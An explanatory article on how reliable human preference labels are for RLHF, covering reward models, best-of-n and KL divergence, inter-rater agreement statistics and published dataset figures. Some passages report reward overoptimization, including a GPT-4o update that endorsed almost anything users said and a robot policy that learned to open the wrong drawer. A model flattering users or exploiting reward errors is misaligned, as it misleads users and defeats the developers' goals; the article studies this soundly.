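# How reliable must a preference signal be before optimizing harder against it helps?

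## What is a preference signal, and what does it mean to optimize against it?

A preference signal is a collection of judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers use these judgments to train AI systems and to choose among their outputs, mostly on tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. Learning to predict text does not by itself make a language model's responses helpful or true. Writing ideal answers by hand is slow, and for qualities like tact there may be no single ideal answer. Comparing two answers is much easier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those comparisons to train a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT trained with RLHF. Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of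 the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The judgments contain errors because labelers misread, hurry and disagree, and the AI models that sometimes replace them also make mistakes. Training pushes a model toward whatever the judgments reward, including what they reward by mistake, so developers have to decide how hard to optimize against them.

### From two responses to a label

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a woman planning her wedding writes that she dreads shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law and offend her. The post is the prompt, and a model produced two summaries of it. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. It covers more of the post, but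 she never quite says she has the first of these doubts. Summary B mentions only her fear of crying and giving offense, which is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

Each of those seven choices is a preference label, which is a recorded judgment by a person or an AI judge of which of two responses to a prompt is better. The researchers picked this pair from ten disputed ones to show a trade-off, so it is harder to judge than most. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe an easy pair in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A person asked who the South African president is. One model gave the outdated answer Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second response.

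Easy and hard pairs usually enter the training data in the same form. Some interfaces ask how much better one response is, some allow ties, and some offer only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone reduces the comparisons to one chosen and one rejected response before training. If a single labeler judged the wedding pair, the record would not show that three of seven colleagues might have disagreed.

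Treating the label as a measurement also assumes that the labeler has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many labelers recovers the signal when they disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) spell out these assumptions in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They think the assumptions hold reasonably well where one response is clearly better, and much less well for contested judgments such as whether a response is harmful.

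### From many labels to a reward model

People cannot judge every response a model produces during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(labeler prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

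Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The four-to-three split on the wedding post corresponds to a gap of about 0.29 (own calculation). Training repeatedly adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the average logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labelers' actual choices. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

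The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change its result. Because a score has no meaning by itself, Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

The formula also has no separate term for carelessness. Suppose one response is plainly better, but labelers pick the wrong one at random a fifth of the time. The fitted gap between the two scores shrinks to about 1.4, the value that matches an 80% preference (own calculation), so the reward model treats a clear case with careless labels as a fairly close case with careful ones. Given enough labels, random mistakes like these shrink the gap but don't reverse the order of the responses.

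### Two ways to optimize, and a gauge for how far

The model that produces the responses is the policy. Developers can optimize it against the reward model in two main ways.

Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone. For the wedding post, it would mean drawing, say, 16 summaries, scoring each one and keeping the highest. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters, so that high-scoring responses become more probable the next time. It usually maximizes the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

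r(response) − β · log [ π(response) / π₀(response) ],

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without this term the policy may drift far from where it began and pick up the reward model's weaknesses in place of real improvements.

The KL divergence between the two policies is the average of the logarithm in that expression over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses that were rare under the old one. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. In three of Stiennon and colleagues' training runs, the policy ended further from its start when a smaller β weakened the penalty: 3.8 nats away with β at 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07, and 19.0 nats at 0.05.

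For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains roughly why. Keeping only a fraction p of the policy's responses gives a divergence of −log p nats. Best-of-n keeps roughly the top 1/n, which would give log n, though the exact figure is a little lower. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the number of samples needed rises quickly, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 per prompt.

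Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier work had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws, as with long texts. If only two equally likely responses exist, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so 6 nats represents a different amount of optimization in each method.

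### Proxy and true quality

The reward model's score is a proxy, an imperfect quantity that the developer optimizes in place of true quality, which the labels are meant to measure. True quality is hard to observe, and having people judge every version of a policy is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges and defined its scores as true quality. Researchers call this a "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

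Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy scores higher on the proxy even on new prompts, but a higher score no longer means that the policy is closer to the goal.

Lambert's main example is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later. The training reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the rest of the reward during reinforcement learning. The model began to endorse almost anything a user told it. It scored well on benchmarks and users in trials preferred it to the previous version, although some expert testers had said it felt off.

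### Three accuracies that are easy to confuse

When people discuss "noisy preferences", they tend to conflate the reliability of one label, the accuracy of a reward model trained on many labels, and the accuracy of that reward model on the responses that optimization produces. These three can be quite different in the same system.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that would repeat if someone measured again, and it is usually judged by how often labelers agree. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The project's reward models matched 72.4% of the labels from people whose judgments they had trained on, and 69.6% of the labels from people they had not trained on. A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because random mistakes cancel over many labels.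 But if a random fifth of labels point the wrong way, even a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would match only 80% of them (own calculation). The similar figures therefore don't show that a reward model is about as error-prone as one labeler.

A reward model can also be less accurate than the labels it learns from, even when those labels are perfect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward model always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no random error. Optimizing against the proxies trained on these labels still eventually lowered the gold score. The proxies were smaller than the gold model and had learned from at most 90,000 comparisons, which cover only some of the responses a policy might produce.

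The signal there was not accurate in the region that optimization reaches. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same failure when people judged the summaries. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was nearly as accurate as a single person on ordinary summaries. When they optimized policies hard against an earlier, smaller reward model, its scores ended up negatively correlated with human preferences.

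A reward model's average accuracy can hide a specific kind of error. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer to score camera images of each attempt. Before training, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in about a sixth of the failures the arm opened the wrong drawer, and successes outscored those only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The average was much higher because most other failures were attempts that got nowhere and scored low. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. When the researchers rewarded actual completion of the task instead, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings hardly changed. This is not overoptimization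 in the strict sense, since the success rate went up, but optimizing against Robometer did increase the error that its average accuracy had hidden.

The accuracy of a reward model on a fixed test set is weak evidence about what training against it will do. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Their theory suggests this is because a wrong score hardly matters on a response that the policy almost never gives, or on one that already scores below the policy's average. Other errors speed up learning by steering the policy away from a mediocre response it would otherwise have settled on.

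Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, predict results well for best-of-n but less well for reinforcement learning, where it also matters whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model. One plausible reason is that best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, where test-set accuracy still applies.

### Why the answer is not obvious

The simple case for optimizing harder is that if a preference signal is right more often than wrong, choosing the higher-scoring of two responses should help, and choosing the highest-scoring of many should help more.

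The case against begins with what a top score means. A response can come first out of 1,000 because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually it is some of both. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest version, in which the score equals true quality plus independent error and both follow a normal distribution. The expected lead in true quality is then the lead in score multiplied by

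Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

When true quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, half of a response's lead in score reflects better quality, on average. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the highest-scoring of 16 responses leads the average response by about 2.5 in score and 1.25 in true quality. For the highest-scoring of 4, the lead in true quality is 0.73 (own calculation). The selected response is worse than its score suggests, but choosing from more responses still improves true quality.

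If all errors were like this, true quality could never fall as the score rose. It did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so some of the errors must have been of another kind. They suggest answer length as an example. Among the responses that labelers saw, longer ones may really have been better, and a reward model can learn from this that longer is always better. Optimization then lengthens responses past the point where extra length helps. Stiennon and colleagues measured a similar bias. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy can move steadily in the direction of such an error, which it cannot do with random noise.

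For a given signal, starting policy and optimization method, let Q(d) be the average true quality of responses when the policy is a distance d from its start. Optimizing harder helps if Q is still rising at the current d, that is, if the next doubling of n, or the next nat of KL divergence, raises true quality. Whether optimizing harder helps is a narrower question than whether optimization has been worthwhile so far. A policy past the peak of Q may still be much better than the starting policy, even though the next step will make it worse.

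## How is reliability worked out from how often raters agree?

A developer has no answer key for preference labels, but can show the same two responses to a second person and see whether the labels match. Psychologists have used this kind of evidence for more than a century to measure intelligence, which has no answer key either. They use agreement between measurements to estimate how much of each measurement is error. The central quantity in their theory is the ratio Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)), which Gao and colleagues used to discount a response's lead in score.

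### True score and error

Psychologists call it classical test theory. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, traces it from a 1904 article by Charles Spearman to a 1968 book by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, which set it out systematically. It treats every observed score as a sum:

X = T + E.

Suppose labelers score how much better response A is than response B on a scale from −3 to 3. X is the score one labeler gives a pair. T, the true score, is the average score that infinitely many comparable labelers would give that pair. E is the difference between X and T. The true score can differ from true quality. If all labelers overrate long answers, T includes that bias, and comparing labelers with each other won't reveal it.

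Because T is an average, E is uncorrelated with it by construction. The theory adds one substantial assumption, that the error in one measurement is independent of the error in another. Now let two labelers score the same set of pairs. The only thing their scores share is T, so the covariance between them equals Var(T). If their errors are also equally large, the correlation between them is

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

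Nobody can observe T, but anyone with two columns of scores can calculate a correlation, and that makes the theory usable.

The reliability estimate depends on the choice of second measurement. Truman Kelley, who did much of the early work on reliability, wanted the second measurement to be comparable to the first but not so similar that people remembered their earlier answers and repeated their errors. He therefore advised against giving the same test twice. With preference labels, a labeler's lasting personal tastes count as part of the true score if she judges the same pair on two different days, but as error if a second labeler provides the second judgment. The two procedures can therefore give quite different reliabilities for the same labels.

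### The ceiling, and what error does to correlations

The correlation between one labeler's scores and the true score is the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.66 gives a correlation of 0.81. The correlation is higher than the reliability because reliability compares two labelers' scores, which both contain error, while the true score contains none. Traub credits the formula to Abelson in 1911 and, independently, to Kelley in 1916. The formula also limits validity, the correlation between a measurement and the true quality it is meant to capture. As long as the errors are random, scores with a reliability of 0.66 cannot correlate with true quality, or with anything else, at more than 0.81.

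The same reasoning gives the correction for attenuation, which was Spearman's original interest. When two quantities are both measured with error, the observed correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

The statistician Karl Pearson had found that brothers correlated at about 0.5 on both physical and mental characteristics. Spearman objected that the mental measurements contained much more error, and he used reliabilities from his own work to correct the figure for mental ability to 0.8. This correction assumes a reliability of about 0.63 (own calculation). Pearson replied furiously that the formula must be wrong because it could produce correlations above 1, and that if two of Spearman's observers really correlated at only 0.22, Spearman must have employed "the most incompetent observers". Spearman answered that sampling error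 could produce values above 1 and that investigators should then write 1.

William Brown raised a more lasting objection. He argued that measurement errors are not really random, and in 1913 he published data that he thought proved it. Spearman had already conceded part of this. He distinguished "regular" from "accidental" errors, said his correction applied only to the accidental ones, and told investigators who found linked errors to design a better experiment. The same limit applies to preference data. Reliability estimates based on agreement account only for random error, which is independent between raters. Errors that raters share increase agreement, so these estimates count them as signal.

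Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* warns that collecting more observations does not close the gap between the observed and the true correlation. For preference data, this means that a pair's label becomes more reliable only if the same pair is rated again, not if more pairs are labeled.

How much more reliable follows from a formula that Spearman and Brown published in adjacent articles in 1910. Adding up k ratings of the same item multiplies the variance of the true part by k² and the variance of the error by only k, because independent errors partly cancel. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters therefore has

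reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

With r = 0.5, four raters reach a reliability of 0.8 and nine reach 0.9 (own calculation), so later raters add much less than earlier ones. The formula also assumes that added raters correlate with the rest as well as the first ones did, so it would not hold for five experts followed by twenty hurried strangers.

### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

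For labels that are either A or B, the obvious statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, shows that this figure is hard to interpret alone because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who choose at random between two equally common categories will agree 50% of the time, and with four equally common categories they will agree 25% of the time. If there are only two categories and both people choose A 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items by chance.

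Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For preference labels, if the interface shuffles which response appears first, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa simplifies to 2A − 1, where A is the raw agreement. Labelers who agree on 73 of 100 pairs have a kappa of 0.46.

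The same rate of agreement gives a lower kappa when one category dominates. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each make yes-or-no judgments on ten items and agree on six. Meg says yes twice and Owen four times. At those rates they would agree on 56% of items by chance, so kappa is only 0.09 (own calculation). If each had said yes half the time, the same 60% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.20.

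Krippendorff's own coefficient, alpha, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Meg and Owen disagree on 40% of items. Their 20 answers consist of 14 noes and 6 yeses, and two of them drawn at random would differ 44.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095. This is close to kappa, so the choice between them hardly matters on simple data like these.

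Alpha handles untidy data better. It accepts any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones, which helps when labelers may answer "slightly better" or "much better". But the result depends on how the analyst weights the disagreements. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items on a five-point scale, with a few ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if every disagreement counts equally, 0.82 if the values are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as equally spaced points. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, favour such weighted coefficients for many labeling tasks, but acknowledge that weighting makes the value even harder to interpret.

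For numerical ratings, the intraclass correlation directly estimates the variance ratio of classical test theory. Suppose two people rate four responses on a seven-point scale and give them 2 and 4, 3 and 3, 5 and 7, and 6 and 6. The variance between the two ratings of a response averages 1, which estimates the error variance of one rating. The four averages are 3, 3, 6 and 6, which have a variance of 3. Averaging two ratings halves the error variance to 0.5, which leaves 2.5 for real differences between responses. The intraclass correlation for one rater is therefore 2.5 / (2.5 + 1), or 0.71. For the average of both raters it is 2.5/3, or 0.83, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts (own calculation).

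The intraclass correlation has several versions, which differ in how they treat constant offsets between raters. If one rater always gives two points more than another, some versions count the difference as error and others ignore it. Such an offset cancels when a labeler chooses between two responses, because a harsh labeler is harsh to both. The versions that ignore offsets are therefore the relevant ones for preference data.

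For A-or-B labels with shuffled positions, kappa also equals the ordinary correlation between two labelers' choices when each choice is coded as +1 or −1. Kappa is therefore the reliability of a single label in classical test theory, and the Spearman–Brown formula can be used to calculate the reliability of several labels averaged together. At 73% agreement, one label has a reliability of 0.46, and five labelers per pair are needed for the share of votes for A to have a reliability of at least 0.8. At 63% agreement, 12 are needed, and at 81%, three (own calculation).

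### Where 0.67, 0.7 and 0.8 come from

Documentation for published datasets often states that rater agreement exceeds some accepted threshold, but these thresholds come from fields that used their data for other purposes.

The thresholds of 0.67 and 0.8 come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as newspaper articles. Carletta's 1996 paper, which brought kappa into research on dialogue, cites Krippendorff's 1980 textbook for the view that content analysts consider values above 0.8 good and allow tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. The paper also repeats his caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on what the coding will be used for. Content analysts usually wanted to correlate two coded variables, and they worried about reliability because unreliable coding lowers the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.3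 and both variables have a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation falls to 0.21, and detecting it takes about twice as many texts (own calculation).

Researchers who give the figure 0.7 by itself usually cite Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook on psychological measurement. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, checked what Nunnally had written. He thought 0.70 was enough in the early stages of research, to save time and energy. He wanted 0.80 for basic research, and where important decisions depend on one person's score, he set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the goal. Lance and colleagues also looked at 40 recent journal articles that cited him for the 0.70 cut-off, and found that only four concerned early research or the development of a new scale.

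*Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) criticizes even Nunnally's stricter figures, calling it misguided to judge a test fit for measuring individuals because its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90. The relevant number is the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one score, which equals the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). Nunnally himself pointed out that at a reliability of 0.90, this error is still almost a third of a standard deviation.

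In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed another scale, which describes ranges of kappa in words. It calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) still uses these bands in comparing a language model's sorting of child welfare records with expert review. On this scale, labelers who agree on 73% of pairs are in moderate agreement, but that rating gives little information about how many of their labels are wrong.

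The content analysts' thresholds would be severe for preference labels, and there is not much reason to apply them. A kappa of 0.67 requires raw agreement of 83.5%, and 0.8 requires 90% (own calculation). Reidsma and Carletta point out in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that people who train a model on labels are not correlating two coded variables. To test how low agreement affects training, they generated 3,000 artificial items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to simulate human coders at every level of kappa from 0 to 1, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. When the coders' mistakes were random, the network could learn despite them even at very low kappa, and its answers matched the correct labels better than they matched the corrupted ones. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and testing it against the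 same coders' labels made it look better than it was. This could happen even at a kappa above 0.8 if the features were only weakly related to the correct labels.

A kappa threshold would have rejected usable data in the first case and accepted misleading data in the second. Estimating how many labels are wrong requires a different calculation.

### From agreement to accuracy, if every pair is equally hard

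Let q be the probability that a labeler picks the better response, and suppose it is the same for every pair and every labeler. "Better" here has to mean the response with the higher true score, the one that labelers in general would favour, since agreement carries no information about anything beyond that. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = q² + (1 − q)².

Solving for the value above one half gives

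q = ½ + ½·√(2A − 1).

At 73% agreement, √0.46 is 0.68 and q is 0.84. Two labelers who are each right 84% of the time will disagree on about 27% of pairs, because either of them may be wrong. On this assumption, about 16% of the labels are wrong, so reading 73% agreement as 27% wrong labels overstates the error rate by more than ten percentage points.

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, applied a version of this conversion to travel plans. They had 203 travel experts compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts judging each pair. Any two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.69% of the time. Allowing for three possible answers rather than two, the researchers calculated that a typical expert was right 83.9% of the time. Their automatic scoring system matched the experts' labels in only 60.29% of cases, but some of those mismatches must be the experts' mistakes. Adjusting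 for these mistakes raised the system's estimated accuracy to 68.9%. This adjustment is a form of Spearman's correction for attenuation.

As a check, Qu and colleagues used the 83.9% to predict that all three experts would agree on 59.4% of items, and the observed figure was 59.0%. This gives the model little support, because a close match was almost guaranteed. With two possible answers, all three raters must agree on exactly (3A − 1)/2 of the items, whatever the items are like, where A is the average agreement rate between pairs of raters. With three possible answers, the share depends only on A and on how often all three raters give different answers, which is rare (own calculation). The check therefore cannot show whether some itineraries were much harder to compare than others.

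### From agreement to accuracy, if pairs differ

Some pairs are easier to judge than others, as the two answers about the South African president were easier to tell apart than the two summaries of the wedding post. A more realistic model therefore lets the true difference in quality vary between pairs and assumes that each labeler perceives it with some error. The label records only whether the perceived difference is positive or negative. The model also assumes that true differences and errors are both normally distributed with mean zero. The correlation between two labelers' perceptions is written r.

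A little geometry connects r to the agreement. Draw the two labelers' perceptions as two directions with an angle between them whose cosine is r. A randomly chosen pair of responses is then a random direction on the same drawing, and the labelers disagree when it lies on the positive side of one and the negative side of the other. The probability of that is the angle divided by 180 degrees. At 73% agreement the angle must be 27% of 180 degrees, or 48.6 degrees, and its cosine is 0.66. In general,

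r = sin(π·(A − ½)).

To get from there to accuracy, replace the second labeler with the true score. One labeler's perception correlates with it at √r, by the square-root rule, and the same geometry gives

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√r)/π.

When r is 0.66, √r is 0.81 and accuracy is 80%. The table shows both conversions for three levels of agreement (own calculations). The middle level is close to the 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labelers, and the other two are near the ends of the range that preference-labeling projects usually report.

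| Raw agreement | Kappa | Accuracy if all pairs are equally hard | Correlation r between perceptions | Accuracy if differences and errors are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 75.5% | 0.40 | 71.7% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 83.9% | 0.66 | 80.2% |
| 81% | 0.62 | 89.4% | 0.83 | 86.3% |

At 73% agreement, kappa is 0.46 and r is 0.66. Kappa is the reliability of the recorded label, while r is the reliability of the rater's perception before the interface reduced it to A or B. The difference between them measures what that reduction loses. Anyone who quotes a reliability for preference data should say which one it is.

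### Why the two conversions disagree

The gap in accuracy is about three to four percentage points. It is more noticeable in the label noise rate, the share of labels that point the wrong way, which is 16% in one case and 20% in the other when raters agree 73% of the time. The gap comes mainly from the assumption about difficulty, and much less from the bell shape of the normal distribution.

Let p be the probability that a labeler is right on a particular pair, and let it vary from pair to pair. Averaging p² + (1 − p)² over all pairs gives

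A = (mean p)² + (1 − mean p)² + 2·Var(p).

When some pairs are harder than others, labelers agree more often, even if their average accuracy is the same. They almost always agree on easy pairs, which raises the overall agreement rate by more than hard pairs lower it. If difficulty varies, the 73% agreement rate therefore implies lower accuracy than it would if all pairs were equally hard. In the normal model, p has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which lowers the accuracy estimate from 84% to 80% (own calculation).

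In a more extreme case, labelers are certain to be right on 46% of pairs and can only guess on the other 54%. Their agreement and accuracy are then both 73%. No mixture with 73% agreement gives lower accuracy, provided that there are no pairs on which labelers are wrong more often than right. For equally skilled labelers with independent errors, raw agreement of 73% therefore means an accuracy between 73% and 84%. The upper limit assumes that all pairs are equally difficult, so it is a poor central estimate. About 80% is a better one, although it assumes for convenience that response quality is normally distributed, which nobody has shown.

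Four or more labels per pair can show whether all pairs are equally hard or labelers are certain about some and guess on the rest. Two or three labels are not enough, for the same reason that the travel experts' unanimity was uninformative. Suppose a developer collects seven labels per pair and any two labelers agree 73% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, the seven labelers should be unanimous on 29% of pairs and split four to three on 9%. If they are certain about 46% of pairs and guess on the rest, they should be unanimous on 47% and split four to three on 30% (own calculation).

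The choice of model also affects how much the errors matter. If all pairs are equally hard, a wrong label is as likely on a pair with a large difference in quality as on a pair with a small one. In the normal model, wrong labels are more likely when the two responses are close in quality. With r at 0.66, labelers are right 92% of the time when the true difference is one standard deviation, but only 56% of the time when it is a tenth of that (own calculation). The normal model implies more wrong labels than the equal-difficulty model, but most of the extra ones are on pairs where one response is only slightly better.

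Some pairs are ties, where both responses are equally good. If labelers must choose one, even two who perceive quality perfectly will agree on ties only half the time. If a fifth of the pairs in a dataset are ties, perfect labelers would agree on 90% of all pairs, for a kappa of 0.8. If 54% are ties, they would agree on only 73%, despite labeling every untied pair correctly. Low agreement may therefore come from careless labelers or from pairs of nearly equal responses, and a dataset with more than a fifth of its pairs tied could not be expected to exceed the content analysts' 0.8 even with perfect labelers.

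## How reliable are human preference labels?

Two people judging the same pair of responses usually agree on which is better 60% to 80% of the time. Most higher figures come from leaving out ties or discarding raters who disagreed. If response quality and rater error are normally distributed, about three in ten labels are wrong at 60% agreement and about one in seven at 80% (own calculation).

### Two people judging the same pair

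OpenAI's summarization project is still among the best documented. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair of summaries, but they drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool so they could compare answers. Excluding comparisons where someone was indifferent, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on the same kind of pair. The hired labelers were therefore no noisier than the researchers who wrote their instructions. Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

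Agreement with researchers varied widely around these averages. It was about 65% when the least proficient labelers compared two summaries from the same policy, which were the hardest pairs, and about 85% when the most proficient labelers compared a model's summary with a human-written one.

Ouyang and colleagues had a team of about 40 contractors, and their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. To check that the results held for other people, they also hired a separate group who supplied no training data. That group agreed 77.3% of the time, although its members had not taken the screening test. The test measured sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful outputs, and neither would obviously make people agree more.

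Anthropic selected its crowd workers for how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations with the AI were, without checking their labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that these workers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time.

Selecting labelers more strictly does not guarantee higher agreement. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested 34 crowd workers and kept the 16 who agreed with its researchers more than 70% of the time. One worker's choice still matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time. A majority is usually more reliable than one person, so two individual workers would have agreed on between 62% and 66% of pairs (own calculation). Subject experts agree no more often than OpenAI's labelers. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024),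 they agreed on 72% of comparisons in mental health and 75% in dietetics.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69.0% of the time about which response was more helpful and 66.5% about safety. When researchers asked for one overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.7%, probably because each worker had to decide how much helpfulness to trade for safety. The students who labeled data for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. Agreement also varies by type of task. In *HREF* (2024), where four people judged each pair, human agreement averaged 67.0% but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 categories.

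### What ties and filters do to the figures

The most quoted figure for agreement between human labelers is probably 81%, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Its 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to 80 questions and could call a tie. The 81% covers only cases where both labelers picked a winner. With ties included, agreement was 63%.

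The published counts suggest that the difference comes largely from ties. In 721 comparisons between two people's votes on the first question of each conversation, the two chose the same winner in about 388, opposite winners in 91 (about 13%), and a tie in 66. In the other 176, one person saw a tie and the other did not, so most of the disagreement was over whether there was a difference worth reporting. If everyone who called a tie had been forced to choose and had guessed, agreement would have been about 71%, close to OpenAI's figures (own calculation).

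People agree less when two responses are close in quality, even if they can call a tie. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had three people compare each pair of responses on a seven-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lowest when the models were similar in strength, as with the largest Llama 2 and ChatGPT, which tied on 31.5% of prompts.

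Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets have much higher agreement figures. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people per pair to choose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no tie. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Kappa was 0.489 in the raw data. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three spanned more than two points. It reached 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero.

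A filter like this produces high agreement from almost any data. If three raters per pair chose among the six options at random and the researchers dropped every pair whose ratings spanned more than two points, the remaining ratings would have a weighted kappa of 0.83. Dropping pairs that average out to zero would raise it to 0.86 (own calculation). The real raters were clearly not guessing, because random ratings would have removed 72% of the pairs at the first step, and the researchers discarded only a small share. The raw kappa of 0.489 is also evidence that they weren't guessing, but the filtered kappa adds almost no further evidence.

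The same caution applies to the larger successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people and filtered them in the same way. They report a weighted kappa of 0.890, with 0.857 for the multilingual part and 0.897 for code, and credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter. Recruitment and quality control may have helped, but the high kappa is not enough to establish that. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings of single responses similarly rose from 0.465 to 0.791 as the vendor and researchers discarded about half of all annotations.

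Removing disputed pairs may be a sensible way to build a training set, but the published agreement then describes the pairs people found easy to agree on, while a policy in training also produces pairs they would dispute. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those left out of the release, and worked out each rater's preference from the difference between the scores of the two responses. Weighted kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each and ties allowed.

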